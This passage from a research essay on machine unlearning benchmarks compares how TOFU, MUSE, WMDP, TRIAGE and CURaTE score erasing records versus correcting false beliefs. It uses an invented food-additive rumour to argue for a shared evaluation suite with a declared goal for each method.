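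On TOFU and MUSE's news articles, most methods barely changed the models. Ataee and Triantafillou think this is because these two benchmarks test record erasure, while WMDP tests concept removal. The model learned about TOFU's invented authors in a short finetuning run, so removing them may require only a slight change. It learned about the pathogens covered by WMDP from a great many pages, along with the ordinary biology it needs to keep. The Harry Potter books fall in between because they are a fixed set of texts but describe one connected world. NPO produced a shift of 13.29% on the books and 0.03% on adjacent text.

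This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in the amount and style of their text, which could affect how strongly each method changes the model. Measuring TOFU's reference model in the same way could help check the explanation. If that model also differs little from the original, a successful method should produce only a small shift. Without that comparison, a shift near zero could mean that the method erased the authors and changed little else, or that it did nothing.

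The additive rumour resembles WMDP's target more than TOFU's, because the model learned it from many pages and connects it with food and health. A good result on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method could deal with the rumour.

TRIAGE has other limits, most of which Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge. A shift shows that the model's sensitivity changed, which can happen whether the knowledge is gone, suppressed or stored differently. The result also depends on the text used to measure it, and nobody knows where in the weights the knowledge was stored. Across the 12 methods, the gap between forget and adjacent shifts was nearly uncorrelated (−0.13) with the same gap in test accuracy. The classes also depend on the model. RMU was classed as a no-op on a 32-billion-parameter model and as collateral dominant on a 7-billion-parameter one.

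A further problem for belief correction is that CoFi does not measure truth, so training a model to believe the rumour more firmly could produce the same shift as correcting it. A large shift on adjacent text might even be a good sign, because a successful correction should change how the model handles recipes and questions about kidney disease.

### When a better score means a worse model

Two of the 2024 benchmarks score high loss in conflicting ways. In RWKU, a higher loss on passages about the target counts as better forgetting, while in MUSE an abnormally high loss counts as failure because it can reveal that the developer tried to remove something. A method that made passages about Stephen King extremely improbable could therefore do very well on RWKU and badly on MUSE.

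A more serious case concerns false information. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) propose a filter that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores a numerical summary of each forgetting request and compares every new prompt with these summaries. If a prompt is similar enough to one, the user gets a stock reply such as "I don't know".

One of their tests uses TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions that tests whether a model repeats misinformation. They score each response by its similarity to a list of refusals, so a model would get no credit for answering the questions correctly. On the first batch of questions, the filter scored 0.99 and the untreated model scored 0.54.

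Bae and colleagues score this way because a model rewarded for moving away from one false answer could pass by giving a different false answer, which happened with gradient ascent in *RESTOR*. But their method also counts a true answer as a failure. They could have compared each response with the truth, which TruthfulQA makes possible.

With this filter, a parent who asked whether the additive causes kidney disease would get the reply "I can't answer that question". A request for a weekly meal plan would probably not resemble the stored question, so it would go to the unchanged model, which would still leave out the additive. The filter stops a model from giving out flagged information, as Bae and colleagues intended, but its high score on "false information unlearning" is not evidence that the model has learned anything true.

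### Three models, five tests

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. As before, 1,000 pages in the training data spread the rumour, 250 deny it, and the developer has found 100 of the false ones. Three teams each produce a model:

- The refusing model has learned to decline questions about the additive and kidney disease, and is otherwise unchanged.
- The matching model behaves exactly like one retrained without the 100 pages.
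- The corrected model says that the rumour is false, explains why people believed it, and plans meals accordingly.

The first test uses questions based on the 100 pages and counts an answer as accurate if it agrees with those pages. Many benchmarks measure forgetting this way, and lower accuracy is better.

| Test | Better result | Refusing | Matching | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forget-set questions | Lower | 0% | 78% | 3% |
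| Distance from the retrained model on those questions | Lower | 78 points | 0 points | 75 points |
| Membership inference (AUC) | Closer to the retrained model's 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| True answers to related questions | Higher | 12% | 30% | 92% |
| Meal plans that treat the additive as safe | Higher | 20% | 22% | 90% |

The first two tests rank the models in opposite orders. The retrained model gives the rumour as its answer 78% of the time, so a model that repeats the rumour less often is further from the retrained one. The corrected model does worst on membership inference because it has learned to recognise the rumour, which makes it good at predicting the rumour pages. It does best by far on the last two tests, which are the only ones a parent would care about.

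Combining the results doesn't settle which model is best, because the winner depends on which tests are included. If each model gets one point for coming first in a test, two for second and three for third, the lowest total wins. The matching and corrected models tie on 9, and the refusing model has 12. Without the meal plans, the matching model wins with 7 points to the corrected model's 8. Without membership inference, the corrected model wins with 6 points to the matching model's 8.

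There is almost no conflict in the singer's case. A model retrained without the choir's page gives her address about 2% of the time, and a model that always refuses differs from that by only two percentage points. This may be why researchers who work on private records have often been content to measure refusals and wrong answers. The conflict arises when a retrained model would still produce the answer the developer wants to change.

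### The case for sharing a suite

Erasure and correction don't need entirely separate benchmarks, because a developer has to check many of the same things for both. Whether a chatbot has forgotten the singer's address or learned the truth about the additive, the result is a failure if it can no longer do arithmetic. Both goals also need tests on closely related facts. For the singer, these might cover the choir's concerts and other people in the village, and for the rumour, other food additives. Both changes also need to hold when the model is compressed and when questions are reworded or translated.

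Separate benchmarks would also make it harder to compare methods. Before Dorna and colleagues built their framework, researchers used different formulas for NPO on TOFU and MUSE, and had introduced RMU only for WMDP. A shared suite would let someone run a method designed for erasure on a correction task and see where it fails. It could also include requests that need both erasure and correction, such as the schoolteacher's.

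Using one set of benchmarks for both goals doesn't require combining the results into a single score. In an average, a good result on a general exam can offset a failure on the unlearning task itself. Rankings can be unstable even within one goal. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on ten metrics and put SimNPO first, but they warned about the limits of the ranking procedure. In K-Bench, the best method depended on the base model.

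### A suite with a declared goal

A better arrangement would have a common core and a separate module for each goal. Before running anything, the developer would have to name the goal and the reference model, as Yoon and colleagues already ask authors to do, and state which examples the method receives and what access an attacker has. Xu and colleagues add that comparisons should state how requests arrive, since a method that handles one request may fail after fifty.

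| Part | What it tests | What it compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | General ability, safe questions near the target, fluent output, and whether results survive rewording, translation and compression | The original model for ability, and the declared reference for the rest |
| Record erasure | Truth ratios, membership inference, skills tested on new problems, and speed of relearning | A model trained without the listed examples |
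| Concept removal | Examples that nobody listed, indirect questions, and the strongest of several attacks | A model trained without the concept |
| Belief correction | True answers, recognition of the false claim, decisions that do not mention it, and response to good and bad arguments | A model trained on the truth from the start |

The correction module could borrow from *RESTOR*, the tests of belief depth and LENS, with questions the model has not trained on.

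A model would have to meet a minimum standard on the core and then pass the module for its declared goal. Results from the other modules would also be shown but would not count towards a total. In the invented example, if all three models met the core standard, the matching model would pass the record erasure module and the corrected model would pass the belief correction module. The refusing model would fail both, but a company that only wanted to stop its chatbot discussing the additive could declare suppression as its goal and test for that instead.

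The reference models are the hardest part to produce. The easiest way to get them would be to invent a small world, as TOFU does, but add errors to it. Researchers could write pages about 500 private people, each of whom appears once, and about 100 made-up substances. They would invent a false rumour about each substance and vary the number of pages that repeat or contradict it. Because they would know which pages were false and what the truth was, they could train all three kinds of reference model. They would withhold some false pages from the unlearning methods to see what happens when a developer has found only some of the errors.

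Benchmark designers should also test their scores, as Dorna and colleagues did. For belief correction, they would compare models that use the truth in decisions with models that only state it when asked. A score based on direct questions would give both groups full marks. Any score that can't separate the two groups should be left out of the correction module.

### What such a suite would miss

In a benchmark, an invented substance is a poor stand-in for a rumour that people have repeated for decades. The TRIAGE results suggest that removing facts taught in a short finetuning run may need much smaller changes than removing knowledge spread through the original training data. Researchers could train small models on the invented world from scratch, but the results might not apply to a chatbot hundreds of times larger. *Confess What You Know* makes a similar point about privacy. Synthetic benchmarks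 deliberately match the forget set to what the model memorised, but a developer handling a real person's request can't be sure that the two match.

For a real rumour in a large model, the reference that the correction module requires would be too expensive to produce. The tester would have to judge the correction by whether the model gives true answers and makes sensible decisions, and might miss damage to its reasoning in a related area.

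The module would also need an answer key, which is easy to write for an invented substance. But a disputed health claim or a misleading selection of true facts again raises the question of who decides what is correct.

No list of decisions can be complete, either. Testers who know about the meal plans can check them, but the same belief might also affect which products a shopping agent buys or how a model summarises a medical record. If the agent can search the web, its behaviour will also depend on pages that change after the test. Once the questions are public, developers can train on them, so the suite would need a private set of questions that its maintainers replace regularly.
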